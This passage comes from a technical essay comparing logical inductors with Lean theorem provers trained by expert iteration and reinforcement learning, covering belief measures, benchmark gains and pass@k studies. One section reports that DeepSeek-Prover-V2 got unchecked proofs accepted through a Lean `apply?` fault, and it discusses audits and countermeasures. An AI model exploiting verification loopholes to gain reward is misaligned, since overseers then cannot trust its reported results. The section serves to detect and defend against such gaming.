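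Self-selection changes which theory the inductor's guarantees apply to. Every deductive process is complete for the theory made up of its own sentences, so the prover's store is complete for everything the prover will ever prove. If that collection is consistent, it can replace Γ in the inductor's basic guarantee. The guarantee concerns efficiently computable sequences of statements, in which a program can write down the nth statement in time polynomial in n, however hard that statement is to prove. If all the statements in such a sequence follow from the eventual store, the inductor learns to give the nth one a probability near 1 by day n, once n is large enough. This guarantee doesn't cover the other theorems of Γ.

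Suppose a simple rule generates a long sequence of theorems, and the prover eventually proves all the even-numbered ones but none of the odd-numbered ones. The inductor must learn to price the even-numbered theorems near 1 well before they are proved, but it need not do so for the odd-numbered ones. Another theorem in the 2016 paper implies that if an odd-numbered theorem never follows from the store, its price settles strictly between 0 and 1, as does the price of a statement that Γ itself leaves undecided.

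Some other properties become weaker or disappear. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's prices tend to match how often the sentences turn out to be true, but only for sequences of sentences that the process eventually proves or disproves. Their results on what an inductor learns about halting programs and about its own beliefs require a theory that can represent every computable function. A store of solved competition problems probably cannot do this, although Peano arithmetic can.

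### What statements teach and what proofs teach

Even if the store were complete, the two learners would use it differently. An inductor receives only the proved statements. Each statement settles some bets, so traders that bet on it gain and traders that bet against it lose. A second proof of the same statement adds nothing for the inductor, because the statement is already in the set. A prover trains on the text of the proofs, so it may learn a different method from the second one.

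Statements without proofs can still be useful to an inductor. Learning that a program halts on each of the first hundred inputs can increase its probability that the program halts on the next one, even if the proofs are too long to read. A prover that trains by imitation has no proofs to copy from such a list, although it could cite the statements as lemmas if someone added them to its library.

A prover can learn a method from one proof and use it on statements with no direct logical connection to the one proved. Lin and colleagues print a typical Goedel-Prover proof of an inequality with three fractions. It shows that the denominators are positive, clears them, and finishes with `nlinarith`, a Lean tactic that can prove many non-linear inequalities automatically. The same approach could work on many other inequalities, but an inductor told only that this inequality holds would not learn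 the approach. However, much of the reasoning happens inside `nlinarith`, so the prover mainly learns from the text when to use the tactic and which facts to give it.

An inductor's list of traders already includes every efficiently computable betting strategy, so it does not need to learn methods from proofs. The theorems it receives determine which strategies make money. A prover has no such list, so it can learn only from its initial training and the examples in its store.

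Extra correct proofs can therefore make a prover worse at some problems. When Lin and colleagues added proofs from mathlib to Goedel-Prover's training data, its score on ProofNet, a benchmark based on undergraduate textbooks, rose from 13.3% to 15.6%, but its score on miniF2F, mostly school competition problems, fell from 56.6% to 54.1%. By contrast, adding more theorems of Γ to a Γ-complete process leaves it Γ-complete, so an inductor that learns from it keeps all its guarantees.

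### False proofs and wrong statements

The discussion so far has assumed that the store contains only theorems. In practice, the software around the checker may accept something that isn't a proof, or a valid proof may establish a statement that differs from the original problem. Only the first error can make the store unsound with respect to Γ, but both affect what the prover learns.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a fault in versions of Lean before 4.20.0. The tactic `apply?`, which searches the library for a useful theorem, could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel's normal checks. Lean marks gaps in proofs with a placeholder called `sorry` and normally warns about them, but in this case it gave no warning. The fault affected at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one on miniF2F and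 two on PutnamBench. The two PutnamBench proofs came from the smaller version of the model, which has 7 billion parameters.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three proofs from one family of models are thin support for such a broad claim. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports a more systematic check. For every proof that compiled, the researchers had Lean print the axioms the theorem depended on and checked for the one behind `sorry`. They found it only in proofs by the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on PutnamBench. That model sometimes wrote similar attempts on other test sets, including miniF2F, but none were accepted. The audit found no such proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2 or a Kimina prover, the other two provers in the audit.

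A prover can still exploit other weaknesses unless the people running it block them. The tactic `native_decide` trusts Lean's compiler as well as the kernel, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that known compiler-related bugs have led to proofs of False, from which every statement follows. They recommend banning or restricting the tactic and checking the axioms behind each proof. The Lean community has released a stricter checking program, comparator, which disallows `native_decide`. *Prover Agent* reports using Lean's standard build command rather than the interactive interface, because the interface had a bug that could let invalid proofs through.

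A false acceptance is particularly harmful in expert iteration because the next model trains on it. If the accepted proof uses a trick that works on any statement, a model that copies the trick will have a higher solve rate on both true and false statements, and the store may collect many more bad entries in the next round.

Wrong statements are more common in the available evidence. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 had mechanical confirmation of a defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Many of the versions overlap and some of the unconfirmed findings may be false alarms, so these figures are not error rates. They also come from benchmarks rather than training stores.

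One problem in an early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, was meant to assume that N was the smallest period of a sequence, but the Lean version assumed that no number below N was a period. Under the definition it used, zero was always a period, so the assumption was impossible and anything followed from it. A proof of that statement is still valid, so listing it does not make the store unsound. An inductor that bets on the formal sentence loses nothing, but a prover learns to look for contradictions in the assumptions, which doesn't help on a correctly stated problem.

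Lean's conventions can also turn a reasonable-looking translation into a false statement. Lin and colleagues give two translations of the problem of proving that if log₁₀ x is a negative real number, then x is between 0 and 1. Goedel-Prover proved the version that starts from x = 10^a, with a negative, in 5 of 16 attempts, but never proved the version that starts from log₁₀ x = a. Lin and colleagues describe both translations as reasonable and attribute the difference to style.

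However, the version the prover failed to prove is false as printed. Mathlib defines the logarithm of a negative number as the logarithm of its absolute value, so when x is −1/2, its logarithm is negative even though x is not between 0 and 1. An enumerator would not find a proof either, so the share of unsolved statements does not measure how incomplete the store is.

Lin and colleagues tried to remove bad translations by having a language model judge each statement four times and discarding it if fewer than half the verdicts were favourable. A single translation from one of their translation models passed 48% of the time, and one from the other passed 80%. Whether a translation passes depends on the judge's knowledge of conventions like the one for logarithms.

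### Adding a brute-force enumerator

Running an enumerator alongside the prover would repair the store's coverage. On day n, the combined set would contain everything in the store, plus every theorem of Γ with a proof of at most n characters. These daily sets would still be finite, computable and nested. If the store is sound, the combined sequence is also Γ-complete, and an inductor that learns from it regains its guarantees for the whole of Γ. In the earlier example, the inductor would have to learn to assign high probability to the odd-numbered theorems too.

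The enumerator would do this even without the prover, but the prover can add theorems earlier. If it finds a 5,000-character proof in its third round, the theorem enters on day 3 instead of day 5,000, and the traders' bets on it are settled much sooner. That might help the inductor learn faster, but Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how computing time relates to speed of learning. They also prove that, for a theory that can represent computable functions, no program can calculate how long an inductor will take to become nearly certain of a given provable sentence. Adding the store doesn't remove this limit.

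In practice, the enumerator would add almost nothing, because exhaustive search can reach only very short proofs. Computing time doesn't matter in the theory of logical inductors, because a day lasts as long as its computations require.

Adding an enumerator also makes unsoundness much more serious. Suppose a checking fault has let a statement that Γ disproves into the store. If nothing in the store contradicts it, the inductor comes to assign high probability to it and whatever follows from it, but the rest of its learning can continue. An enumerator will eventually list the statement's negation, and from that day on no truth assignment is consistent with the whole set.

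Whether a trader exploits the market depends on the value of its holdings under the truth assignments that remain possible each day. Once none remain, no further gains count. Only finitely many days of trading then matter, and no trader can make unlimited gains in that time, so every computable sequence of prices qualifies as a logical inductor, including one that gives every sentence a probability of one half forever. Step 2 of the algorithm also fails, because it needs possible truth assignments to set the traders' budgets. The combined process therefore needs a reliable check on each of the prover's proofs before its statement enters the set.

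The prover itself would gain little from the repair. Completeness guarantees that each theorem eventually appears, but the prover needs useful proofs to imitate within a limited number of training rounds. An enumerator could supply only very short proofs in that time, and a statement with a solve rate of zero would usually stay unsolved.

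## What in a prover plays the part of a probability, and how could timely learning be measured?

A logical inductor's prices are its probabilities. A prover outputs proofs, so its degree of belief in an unproved statement has to come from some other number in the system. The candidates are the policy's probability of writing a proof, the critic's estimate, and the probability a language model outputs when asked whether the statement is true. These estimate different things, and only the last is meant to estimate whether the statement is true.

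### The policy's probability of a proof

If the steps of a particular proof have probabilities p₁ to p_L, the policy writes that proof with probability a = p₁ × … × p_L. *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) uses b for the combined probability of any other proofs that may also work, so one attempt succeeds with probability a + b. Suppose a known proof has three steps with a probability of 0.5 each, and b is 0.075. Then a is 0.125, a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time, and at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds 97% of the time. Counting only the known proof would give 88% for 16 attempts.

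As a measure of belief, a + b can show that a statement is true but not that it is false. If the checker is sound, a false statement has no accepted proof, so any value above zero guarantees that the statement is true. If the value is zero, the statement may be false, or this policy may just be bad at proving it. A prover might prove a statement in 2% of attempts, never prove its negation, and fail the rest of the time. The two probabilities then add up to 0.02, whereas an inductor's prices for a sentence and its negation approach a sum of 1.

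Measuring a + b also cannot reveal a prover's belief in a statement before a proof exists. An estimate from repeated attempts stays at zero until Lean accepts a proof, and calculating a requires already having the proof.

Some search programs use the policy's confidence in individual steps. *HunyuanProver* (2024) describes a step-by-step prover for Lean that uses the average log probability of the tokens in a tactic to guide its first searches, before there is enough data to train a critic. This score measures how readily the policy would write the step, but a step can be typical of the training data and still not lead to a proof.

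### What a critic estimates

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* defines the ideal value of a partial proof as the probability of eventually turning it into a valid proof. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, also limits the number of steps that remain. For a critic trained on search results, the quantity is roughly

V(g) = the probability that this prover finds an accepted proof of g within this budget.

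V(g) changes when the prover improves or gets more computing time, while the truth of g stays the same.

GPT-f's critic predicts whether the prover's searches proved a goal. Polu and Sutskever also trained it on the goals from human-written proofs, all labelled as proved. They call its estimate a "provability function", but a goal is labelled "unproved" whenever searches limited to 128 goals each failed to prove it, whether it is false or just difficult to prove.

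In HyperTree Proof Search, the critic's two possible outputs are the words PROVABLE and UNPROVABLE. Lample and colleagues describe the critic more accurately as estimating "our ability to find a proof for this goal". For goals that the search neither solved nor ruled out, the training target is the search's own running average, which includes the critic's earlier estimates. With eight searches per theorem, the system proved 57.4% of a Metamath test set with the critic and 52.2% without it. But a critic can improve a search by ranking goals well, even if its probabilities are all too high or too low.

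AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic it applies, so Hubert and colleagues train its critic to predict minus the number of tactics left in the longest branch of the proof. The critic outputs this prediction as a probability distribution over 64 bins. It learns only from finished proofs and disproofs, because the network's training data excludes failed attempts. It therefore estimates how long a proof will be if one exists, and it produces a length even for a false goal.

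AlphaProof's search converts this length into a number between 0 and 1, which looks like a probability. With the published discount of 0.99, a goal that needs s more tactics gets a score of 0.99^(s−1). A goal that needs ten more tactics scores 0.91 and one that needs a hundred scores 0.37, although both may be equally certain to have proofs.

*HunyuanProver* has two kinds of critic. One learns from labels of +1 and −1 whether a position can lead to a proof, and the other predicts the number of steps remaining. The value function in *Compile to Compress* learns from pairs of positions in which one is more promising than the other. Adding the same amount to all its scores doesn't change how the search chooses, so a score of 0.9 has no meaning on its own.

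### A true statement with a value near zero

Polu and Sutskever used a program that generates Metamath proofs of arithmetic facts, and its proofs of correct divisions with 18-digit numbers average 292 steps. An ordinary GPT-f search expands at most 128 goals, which limits the proof to 128 steps, and the larger searches in the final benchmark stopped at 256. GPT-f therefore cannot prove such a division unless a much shorter proof exists. Running more searches doesn't help, because each one starts over.

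An accurate critic for GPT-f should give this statement a value near 0. But anyone can confirm the division by multiplying, so the probability that it is true should be near 1. A logical inductor's price would also approach 1 for a computable sequence of such divisions, since a trader can do the arithmetic and buy any underpriced share.

Critics still provide some information about truth. If the checker is sound and the critic's estimates are accurate, the chance of finding a proof of a statement is at most the chance that the statement is true. The same holds for its negation. So if the critic gives a statement 0.3 and its negation 0.1, the probability that the statement is true lies between 0.3 and 0.9. For the 18-digit division, both values are near 0, because the negation has no proof and the prover cannot find one for the statement. The range then runs from 0 to 1, so the critic provides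 no information about whether the statement is true.

### Asking a language model

One can ask a language model directly for the probability that a formal statement is true. The wording of this question separates truth from difficulty, though the answer may still reflect both. The answer may also depend little on the store of verified proofs, because the model was also trained on informal mathematics and may have learned that statements following "prove that" are usually true. Expert iteration trains the policy to write proofs, so any effect on the model's answers to questions about truth is a by-product.

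Recent systems do ask language models to judge goals, but mostly to predict how the search will go. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a search program in which a language model predicts the dollar cost of finishing a proof of a goal. The model chooses one of seven cost ranges, and its instructions include 40 examples from earlier runs. The program combines the prediction with the actual costs of attempts by averaging their logarithms. If the model predicts $0.10, the first completed attempt costs $0.40, and the prediction counts as one observation, the new estimate is $0.20. A failed attempt raises the estimate by a fixed factor, so the estimate rises in the same way for a false goal as for a true goal that is too hard.

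LEVER's proof-writing agent can also report that a goal is false. This is a judgement about truth, but it is a yes-or-no answer rather than a probability, and Lean does not check the informal reason the agent gives for it.

### Evidence on calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the statements it rates at 70% turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. A critic's calibration is judged by whether the search succeeds instead of whether the statement is true. Measurements of either kind of calibration are hard to find for formal mathematics, and the clearest one from 2026 is small.

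*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested a Lean prover built from general language models with no extra training. The system first writes five complete proofs of each theorem. If Lean rejects them all, a language model acting as critic reads the statement, the attempts and Lean's verdicts, and estimates the probability that a further search will succeed. If the estimate is below a threshold, the theorem gets a smaller search budget. The researchers ran the system on the 244 theorems in miniF2F's test set with two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The first five attempts left 69 theorems unproved with Haiku and 95 with Luna.

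| Theorems left after five attempts | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's rating 0.6 or higher | 13 | 18 |
| Of these, solved by the search | 11 (85%) | 14 (78%) |
| Marked false by the critic | 9 | 12 |

In the main run for each model, the search solved 54% of all the remaining theorems with Haiku and 56% with Luna, so a high rating did pick out easier theorems. The samples are too small to show more. With 11 successes out of 13, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 96%. The low ratings are harder to judge because theorems with low ratings got less search, which made them more likely to remain unsolved. A fair test would give every theorem the same budget. Acharya and colleagues had a practical aim, and the critic's budget decisions did cut the cost of the search by 21 to 29%.

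The critic's verdicts of "false" are the closest thing here to a test of belief in a theorem's truth. The search later proved one of the 21 theorems the critic had marked false, and most of the others were probably true as well. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof proved 99.6% of a corrected version of the same test set, so most of the verdicts can be right only if the version used for VERITAS still contained many faulty statements. More likely, the models often marked true theorems false because they could not prove them.

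Jain and colleagues checked LEVER's predictions of effort against the actual effort on 64 held-out goals. The result would be the same whether or not the model could tell true goals from false ones.

### A test with an indexed family

Logical inductors learn in a timely manner, which means that by day n they give the nth statement in a suitable sequence nearly the right probability, once n is large enough. The theory does not bound how large n must be. To test a prover for something similar, an experimenter needs a family of theorems whose proofs get longer as n grows, and false statements that resemble those theorems.

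Addition in Metamath is one possibility. The average length of a proof from the generator used for GPT-f is 19 steps for 3-digit numbers, 48 for 9-digit numbers and 94 for 18-digit numbers. The test could run as follows:

1. For each number of digits n, generate at least 100 correct sums. Make a false twin of each by changing one digit in the middle of the answer.
2. Before training and after every round, ask the model for the probability that each statement is true. Allow no proof search, and keep a strict limit on the length of its reasoning.
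3. Let the prover attempt the sums and their negations in each round with a fixed budget, and train on whatever it proves.
4. For each n, record the first round in which the average probability for the true sums passes 95% and stays there, and the first round in which the prover proves most of them.

Changing the last digit would make the false twins too easy to detect, because a model could check that digit without doing the rest of the sum. The negations matter because a store of only true sums might teach the model that every statement of this form is true. The limit on reasoning keeps the model from proving each sum informally before it answers.

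The table shows invented data for three imaginary provers over ten rounds. To keep the comparison simple, the provers find their proofs in the same rounds and differ only in their stated probabilities.

| Digits | Proofs found | Prover A passes 95% | Prover B passes 95% | Prover C passes 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | round 1 | round 1 | round 1 | before training |
| 9 | round 3 | round 2 | round 3 | before training |
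| 18 | round 6 | round 3 | round 6 | before training |
| 36 | not by round 10 | round 4 | not by round 10 | before training |
| Average probability for false twins in round 10 | – | 3% | 15% | 96% |

Prover A shows learning ahead of proof. Its probabilities pass 95% one round before the proofs for 9-digit sums, three rounds before for 18-digit sums, and at least seven rounds before for 36-digit sums. It also gives the false twins low probabilities. Prover B becomes confident only when it finds proofs, so its probabilities add no information beyond the record of what it has proved. Prover C gives almost every statement a high probability, true or false, so it would look like the best of the three if the test left out the false twins.

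Prover A's result would still need a control, because training might have improved how the model answers questions in general, while its knowledge of addition came from pretraining. The control could be a copy of the model trained for the same number of rounds on unrelated proofs. If the copy's probabilities rose just as early, the proofs of shorter sums would not be the cause.

Timeliness alone would not distinguish Prover A from Prover B. If each round counts as a day and n is the number of digits, the deadline for 18-digit sums is round 18. Prover B meets it simply by finding the proofs in round 6. In the theory, proofs can arrive long after day n, and a test needs a family of statements whose proofs arrive that late. The experimenter also has to decide in advance which round corresponds to each n, since a generous enough schedule would make any prover look timely.

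The choice of belief measure also affects the result. Since Prover A had not proved the 36-digit sums by round 10, an accurate critic would have kept their value near zero throughout. An experimenter relying on the critic would conclude that Prover A had not learned the pattern, when it had only failed to write the proofs. A critic's estimate can rise before the first proof appears, but it is still a forecast of the prover's own success.

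The stated probability may not reflect a pattern that the model has learned but doesn't use in its answers. In 2020 Polu and Sutskever suggested, as future work, training a linear classifier on the network's internal activations to see whether it can separate true Metamath statements from false ones. In the test above, the classifier could learn from short sums and then supply the probabilities for longer ones.

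### Finite errors and finite tests

No result of this test could establish whether a prover is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues (2016, appendix G.7) prove closure under finite perturbations, which means that if two computable sequences of prices differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is.

To see why, suppose someone replaces an inductor's prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and some trader can exploit the altered market. In the original market, a second trader with the altered early prices written into its program could place the same orders as the first from day 1,000,001 onwards. The two traders' winnings would differ only by what they gained or lost in the first million days, which is a limited amount. If the first trader's gains are unlimited, the second's are too, so it can exploit the original market. Since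 no trader can exploit the original market, none can exploit the altered one.

Training runs are finite, so no record from the test can establish or rule out logical induction. Prover C's ten rounds of agreeing with almost everything could be the start of a logical inductor, if the 2016 algorithm set the prices from day 11. Prover A could follow its ten good rounds by assigning probability one half to every sentence forever, and a trader could then make unlimited profits by buying shares in theorems as they were proved. The test can measure how closely a prover's behaviour resembles timely learning over the rounds and statements it covers, and it can compare one prover with another.

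## Do provers improve on theorems they have never proved?

The test in the previous section would measure a prover's beliefs, but most published experiments measure only what it proves. The evidence on whether provers learn general patterns therefore consists mainly of solve rates. What a rising solve rate shows depends on whether the prover trained on the statements used to score it.

Some researchers let the prover search for proofs of the test statements and train on any it finds, without ever showing it human proofs of them. Lample and colleagues call this the transductive setup. It suits someone who wants to prove as many conjectures as possible from a fixed list. The results are weak evidence of how well the prover would do on other statements, because it can improve by working through the list one item at a time.

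Only unseen statements matter for the comparison with logical inductors. Once the deductive process has listed a theorem, assigning it a high probability requires only looking it up.

### HyperTree Proof Search on seen and unseen theorems

The best-known result for HyperTree Proof Search, from 2022, came from training on the test statements. Lample and colleagues set aside 1,000 Metamath theorems and trained a model on human proofs of the others. With their search, this model proved 65.4% of the 1,000, compared with 56.5% for GPT-f after expert iteration. When they added the 1,000 statements, without proofs, to the system's online training, it proved 82.6%.

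The 65.4% figure comes from 32 searches per theorem, while the 82.6% figure counts every theorem that the system proved at least once during training. The finished model proved 81.2% in 32 searches. Lample and colleagues also kept a second set of 1,000 theorems out of training altogether, which allows a direct comparison.

| Metamath theorems | Searches per theorem | Before online training | After online training | Gain in points |
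|---|---|---|---|---|
| In online training | 8 | 61.0% | 81.0% | 20.0 |
| In online training | 32 | 65.4% | 81.2% | 15.8 |
| Never seen | 8 | 55.8% | 65.6% | 9.8 |
| Never seen | 32 | 61.2% | 72.4% | 11.2 |

The prover improved on theorems it had never tried. With 8 searches, its gain on them was about half as large as on the training theorems, and with 32 it was about 70% as large. Going from 8 to 32 searches added 6.8 points on the unseen theorems but only 0.2 on the training theorems, where the finished model either found a proof quickly or hardly ever found one.

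A prover that trains on the test statements also gets many more attempts at them, which could explain part of its gain. Lample and colleagues checked this in a smaller run by giving a model with fixed weights the same number of attempts. That model levelled off at 66%, while the model that kept learning passed 74% after seven days, so most of the difference must come from training.

Their experiments in Lean provide a second comparison, because two provers each trained on one set of competition problems and were tested on the other's. One trained on 327 practice problems that Polu and colleagues had collected, and the other trained on the validation half of miniF2F.

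| Problem set | Before online training | After training on this set | After training on the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 20.8% | 42.5% | 32.1% |
| miniF2F validation | 38.5% | 58.6% | 47.5% |

Scores on each set rose 20 to 22 points when the prover trained on that set, and 9 to 11 points when it trained on the other. The larger gains are somewhat inflated because they count any success during training, and each practice problem had been attempted about 250 times after one day, while the other figures come from 64 attempts. Neither prover trained on the test half of miniF2F, where the starting model scored 35.3% and the two provers scored 40.6% and 41.0%.

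These gains on unseen statements are real but limited in scope. The Metamath theorems come from a random split of one library, so an unseen theorem may closely resemble theorems in the training set. The Lean problems all come from school mathematics or competitions.

### DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover

Researchers usually report progress in later provers on miniF2F's 244 test problems. With 32 attempts per problem, the first DeepSeek-Prover solved 46.1%, according to figures Lin and colleagues collected. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 48.2% before reinforcement learning and 50.0% after it. Goedel-Prover solved 57.6%, about 28 more problems than the first DeepSeek-Prover. Lin and colleagues also tracked Goedel-Prover on four sets of problems over successive training rounds and described its improvement as relatively consistent.

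The growth of a prover's store of proofs is a poor guide to how much it improves on other theorems. Goedel-Prover's store grew almost thirteenfold during training. The prover also found proofs for 29,700 problems in Lean Workbook, nearly twice as many as earlier provers had, but those problems were among its training statements. On the much harder PutnamBench, it solved 7 of 644 problems with 512 attempts at each. ABEL, an earlier prover, had also solved 7, with 596 attempts.

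Even miniF2F may contain problems whose translations were in Goedel-Prover's training set. Some of its problems come from the American competitions AMC and AIME, and so do some of the problems in Numina, which supplied most of Goedel-Prover's statements. The prover would not have seen formal proofs of these problems, but it could have practised proving the problems, as HyperTree Proof Search did with its 1,000 theorems.

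### Lean-STaR

Goedel-Prover improved on its predecessors in several ways, including a larger supply of statements and more varied translations, so we can't tell from its score how much expert iteration contributed. *Lean-STaR* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2024), by a different team, came closer to isolating that contribution. The team wanted a prover that reasons in English before each proof step.

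Mathlib contains proof steps but not the thinking behind them, so the team gave GPT-4 a position from a mathlib proof, along with the tactic the human author used next, and asked it for the reasoning leading from the position to the tactic. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write such a thought before each tactic. In one round of expert iteration, the model attempted mathlib theorems and trained on its successes. The team also ran expert iteration on a model that wrote only tactics.

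| Training | miniF2F, 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| Human proof steps | 41.3% |
| Human proof steps, then expert iteration | 43.0% |
| Steps with written reasoning | 43.4% |
| Steps with written reasoning, then expert iteration | 45.4% |

Expert iteration added 1.7 points without written reasoning and 2.0 points with it, or four to five of the test's 244 problems. Written reasoning added slightly more, 2.1 points before expert iteration and 2.4 after it. These differences are small, but written reasoning also helped more than expert iteration with a weaker starting model. Expert iteration alone raised that model's score from 29.5% to 30.7%, and written reasoning alone raised it to 32.8%.

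The practice theorems came from mathlib and the test problems from competitions, so the model had to apply what it learned to a different kind of mathematics. Lin, Sun and colleagues also tested the weaker model on 320 mathlib theorems from a split designed to require lemmas that the training proofs did not use. It solved 30.6% after training on human steps, 35.6% after training that included GPT-4's written explanations, 38.4% after one round of expert iteration, and 39.4% after two. The two rounds added about 12 theorems. This is some of the better evidence that expert iteration helps on unfamiliar theorems, although GPT-4's explanations helped more.

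### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

The scores compared in these papers are now far out of date. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) leaves miniF2F out of its tests because modern models have essentially saturated it. The system it describes, also called h1, is the loop described earlier, in which a language model keeps revising a Lean proof while its weights stay fixed. The table shows h1's results as of October 2026.

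| Benchmark | Content | Solved by h1 |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | University competition problems | 670 of 672 in one run each; all 672 with further runs |
| FATE-X | Algebra at or beyond the level of PhD qualifying exams | 90 of 100 |
| FC100-solved | Research conjectures with known informal solutions | 78 of 100 |
| FormalQualBench | Theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams | 14 of 23 |

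About a year and a half earlier, Goedel-Prover led the PutnamBench rankings by solving only seven problems. Aleph Prover has also solved all 672 problems.

These results come from general-purpose models. GPT-5.5 solved the 670 PutnamBench problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other results in the table. Their developers may have trained them on Lean proofs that a checker accepted, but Moalla and colleagues describe most frontier models as black boxes. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the improvement came from expert iteration, other kinds of reinforcement learning or better general reasoning.

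Specialised training is no longer necessary for a leading score. In h1, the inexpensive open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 FATE-X problems, while the published score for Leanstral 1.5, a model trained for Lean, is 34. DeepSeek V4 Flash also solved 64 of the research conjectures, compared with 50 for AlphaProof. These are not controlled comparisons because the systems had different budgets.

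Specialised provers still matter among small models. The February 2026 version of *Prover Agent* reports 88.1% on miniF2F and 25 problems solved on PutnamBench, using provers with 7 and 8 billion parameters trained on verified proofs. Part of this performance comes from the system around the provers, which proposes and proves helpful lemmas before returning to the original problem.

The general models can prove theorems they have not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol came out before the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and solved all six problems in h1. It also settled eight problems that a public collection of formal conjectures had listed as open. These results are much stronger evidence of generalisation than a few extra points on miniF2F, but they are not evidence about expert iteration.

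### New abilities or likelier answers?

A model that proves more unseen statements after training may have become able to find proofs it could not find before, or it may need fewer attempts to find proofs it would eventually have found without the training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second explanation. They compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on informal mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment,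 training raised the single-attempt success rate from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 fell.

An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose half the problems in a test are easier and half are harder. The original model solves each easier problem in 10% of attempts and each harder one in 1%. Training raises the rate on the easier problems to 50% but lowers the rate on the harder ones to 0.2%. The average pass@k is then as follows.

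| Attempts per problem (k) | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 25.1% |
| 16 | 48.2% | 51.6% |
| 128 | 86.2% | 61.3% |
| 512 | 99.7% | 82.1% |
| 4,096 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The trained model is far ahead at first because it solves the easier problems almost immediately. By 128 attempts, both models have solved nearly all the easier problems, so which one leads depends on the harder ones. The original model is five times as likely to solve a harder problem in any attempt. If training had raised the success rates on both easier and harder problems, the trained model would have been ahead at every number of attempts until both curves approached 100%.

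The last row also shows that a pass@k curve cannot prove a solution was impossible before training, because a model with any chance of solving a problem will eventually solve it given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would include a correct answer if k were astronomically large. Their claim is about practical numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that a trained model solved. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. Guessing is a more serious worry, because the mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so they read the solutions to the hardest school problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25,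 and the trained model for 23 of 25. The curves also crossed in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. One distilled model outperformed the same model before distillation at every k tested. Training on Lean-STaR's written reasoning was also a form of distillation, since the reasoning came from GPT-4, and it helped more than training on the model's own successes.

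The dispute was still open in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* appeared. A curriculum is relevant because training on intermediate problems might help a prover solve a problem it had failed on every previous attempt.

### The crossing in Lean

A proof checker rules out lucky answers, so formal proof is a cleaner setting for this question. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found the crossing there too, in *Rewarding the Unlikely*. They trained the supervised version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on 9,600 theorems with GRPO, which compares a group of proofs of the same statement. On 200 held-out theorems, training greatly improved the results for 1 to 16 attempts, but with several hundred attempts the trained model did worse than the original model.

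Their explanation starts with the probability of at least one success in N attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the solve rate for a single attempt. Suppose training multiplies p by 1.2.

| Starting success rate | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@512 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% to 60% | none; already about 100% |
| 1 in 512 | 0.20% to 0.23% | 63% to 70% |

To improve the score with 512 attempts, training has to raise the probability of proofs that currently appear about once in 512 attempts. He and colleagues checked whether GRPO does this. For each theorem, they ranked the sampled proofs by their probability before training, then looked at which correct ones had become more probable. Training had usually raised the probability of the common ones but almost never that of the rarest. They call this rank bias. They note that nothing in GRPO's objective favours common proofs, and suspect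 that the bias comes from the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

They counteracted the bias by rewarding common proofs less. In a group of 32, the most probable proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it is correct, and the rarest gets almost 1 if it is correct. Incorrect proofs still get 0. Taking more than one training step on each batch also helped, because the common proofs soon reach GRPO's limit on how far a probability can move, and the later steps then reinforce only the rare ones.

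The training run also served as a test on new theorems, because the model saw each theorem only once and made all 32 of its attempts then. The starting model, with no further training, solved 7,707 of the 9,600 theorems. The model solved 7,860 when trained with ordinary GRPO and 8,065 when trained with both changes. So ordinary GRPO helped on new theorems from the same source, and the changes more than doubled the gain.

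These figures are for reinforcement learning, and expert iteration could behave differently. Goedel-Prover's rule of storing one proof per solved statement should protect rare successes. But the program picks that proof at random, so if 12 of 15 accepted proofs take the same approach, the stored proof has an 80% chance of taking it too. Expert iteration could still narrow the range of proofs a model writes. He and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xingyu Dang and colleagues, which found that expert iteration reduced diversity and lowered pass@N. The study also found that averaging the final weights with those of an early checkpoint reduced the damage.

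The table uses the published scores of several provers to show whether each one's lead over an earlier model, in percentage points, shrinks as attempts increase.

| Comparison | Test | Lead with fewer attempts | Lead with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
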